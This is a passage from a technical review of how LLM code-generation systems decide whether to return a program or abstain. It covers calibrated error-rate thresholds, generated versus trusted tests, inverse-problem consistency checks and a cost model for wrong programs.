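Exact grouping also ignores partial agreement. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) bases the decision on how much the programs' behaviour differs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on LiveCodeBench, its best measure correlated at −0.62 with the share of tests passed, compared with −0.24 for a measure that uses only the groups. However, a program that passes most of its tests can still be wrong.

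### Setting the threshold with trusted labels

If similar tasks with trusted tests are available, a system can use them to limit the error rate itself. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, control the false discovery rate, the share of returned programs that are wrong:

1. The model writes one program for each calibration task.
2. Each program gets a score, by default its average log-probability per token.
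3. For a given threshold, the method counts the wrong programs among those that score above it and calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate.
4. It looks for the lowest threshold at which this limit stays within the allowed error rate.

If none of n answered calibration tasks is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − δ<sup>1/n</sup>, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. The 45-task result uses this formula. The method uses a smaller δ because it tries several thresholds, and it adds five percentage points to account for incorrect programs that pass a finite set of tests.

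The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Allowed error rate | Wrong if it answers everything | Wrong among returned programs | Tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

The system needed to decline tasks only on APPS, because GPT-4o already met the target on the other three benchmarks. It still declined most HumanEval tasks, probably because the small benchmark left too few calibration tasks for a tight limit. A program counts as correct here if it passes about 65% of the tests. This low threshold made little difference on APPS, where 22.7% of returned programs failed at least one test, nearly the same as the share that counted as incorrect.

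The expected outputs in these tests come from a reference solution, which a fuzzer runs on many inputs. If a model had written the expected outputs, the guarantee would cover only agreement with the model's tests. A program that made the same mistake as the tests would count as a success, and adding calibration tasks labelled the same way would not reveal the mistake.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, use trusted tests for calibration but only generated tests afterwards. For a new task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests. The system drops tests that make many programs crash or produce widely varying outputs, because the inputs in those tests are probably invalid. In one version, it then declines the task if no group of agreeing programs is large enough. Faulty generated tests don't invalidate the calibration guarantee,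 because they affect only the score used to decide whether to decline, and the trusted tests measure how well that score works. Worse generated tests should mainly make the system decline more tasks.

The system should decline a task if there is more than a 20% chance that three sampled programs would all be wrong. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval, only 24% of the tasks it declined met this criterion when it treated the raw generated tests as correct. Calibration raised the figure to 44%, and filtering the tests raised it to 73%.

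The guarantee limits the average risk to 20%, with 90% confidence. Risk here means the chance that all three programs are wrong, and a declined task counts as zero risk, so the average risk on accepted tasks can exceed 20%. In one MBPP experiment, the system declined about 30% of the tasks, so the limit would allow an average risk of 29% on the rest. A user who receives one program instead of three faces a higher risk.

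Both guarantees also assume that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. When Zhou, Li and colleagues calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, the share of justified refusals for Qwen fell from 73% to 41%. It changed little for two of the other three models and rose for the third. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so the changes could be larger on a company's own code.

### Checking against a different problem

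Dai and colleagues look for stronger evidence on the task itself. Their system has the model also solve a related problem that should require a different algorithm, often the inverse of the original. If the task is to square a number, the related problem is to return every number with a given square, so the right answer for 4 is both −2 and 2. The system runs solutions to both problems and checks whether they are consistent with each other. If no pair is consistent, it returns nothing. A wrong program can pass only if the other program contains a matching mistake or the test inputs don't reveal the inconsistency.

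On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the programs that the method returned were correct more often, by 7 percentage points on average, than those returned by a rule that requires at least half of the programs to agree. The method can also find correct programs when they are rare. On one task, it returned a correct program even though only 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct and 23% shared a mistake. It used 4.9 times as many tokens as choosing the largest group.

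Dai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how models make mistakes, a match of this kind is on average better evidence than agreement between two solutions to the original problem, but their proof doesn't limit the error rate. In about a third of the failures, the system returned a wrong program. In half of those cases, the solutions to the original and related problems had matching mistakes, often because the model had solved the inverse problem by calling its own solution to the original, which repeated the error. In the other two thirds of the failures, the system missed a correct program, usually because the model couldn't solve the related problem.

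### Dropping the checker but keeping the program

A system can also ignore an unreliable checker and still return a program. When none of its reference programs reaches the reliability threshold, ExeCRE continues repairing the initial program using only the public tests. Dong and colleagues chose this fallback so that a faulty reference can't make a correct program appear to fail.

The fallback gives no assurance about the returned program, which may have passed only a few examples. The threshold is not a guarantee either when ExeCRE uses generated tests, because the reliability estimate assumes that errors are independent.

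### What a wrong program costs

As in the analysis by Stroebl and colleagues, let a correct program be worth 1 and no program 0, and let a wrong one cost c. If a program is correct with probability q, returning it is worthwhile when q > (1 − q)c, or

q > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong program costs 19 times as much as a correct one is worth, the required probability is 95%.

On APPS, GPT-4o returns a correct program for 57% of tasks and a wrong one for 43% if it answers everything. With the threshold, it returns a correct program for 26%, a wrong one for 8% and nothing for 66%. Answering everything is better if c is below about 0.9, and using the threshold is better if c is between 0.9 and 3.5. Above 3.5, the wrong programs returned with the threshold do more harm than the correct ones do good, so the system needs a stricter threshold or should return nothing.

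If there is only one candidate and errors would do little harm, the system should usually return the program without a checker, since a filter can only discard it. If there are several candidates but no trusted tests, and a user would quickly notice errors, a vote is a reasonable choice.

Rejecting every program that fails a check makes sense when the tests are trusted, or when a generated checker has accepted known correct programs and rejected faulty ones. If an unaudited checker rejects every candidate, the checker itself may be broken, as a third of GPT-6-astra's scripts were. The system can then ignore the checker and choose by a vote among the candidates if a wrong answer would do little harm, or return nothing if it would do serious harm.

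When errors would be serious, the system should return a program only if its answers on similar tasks with trusted tests have been correct at a rate of at least c/(1 + c). Agreement among 95% of the programs, or an estimated reliability of 0.95, doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance of being correct. Without trusted results to calibrate these numbers, a person should review the program before anyone uses it.
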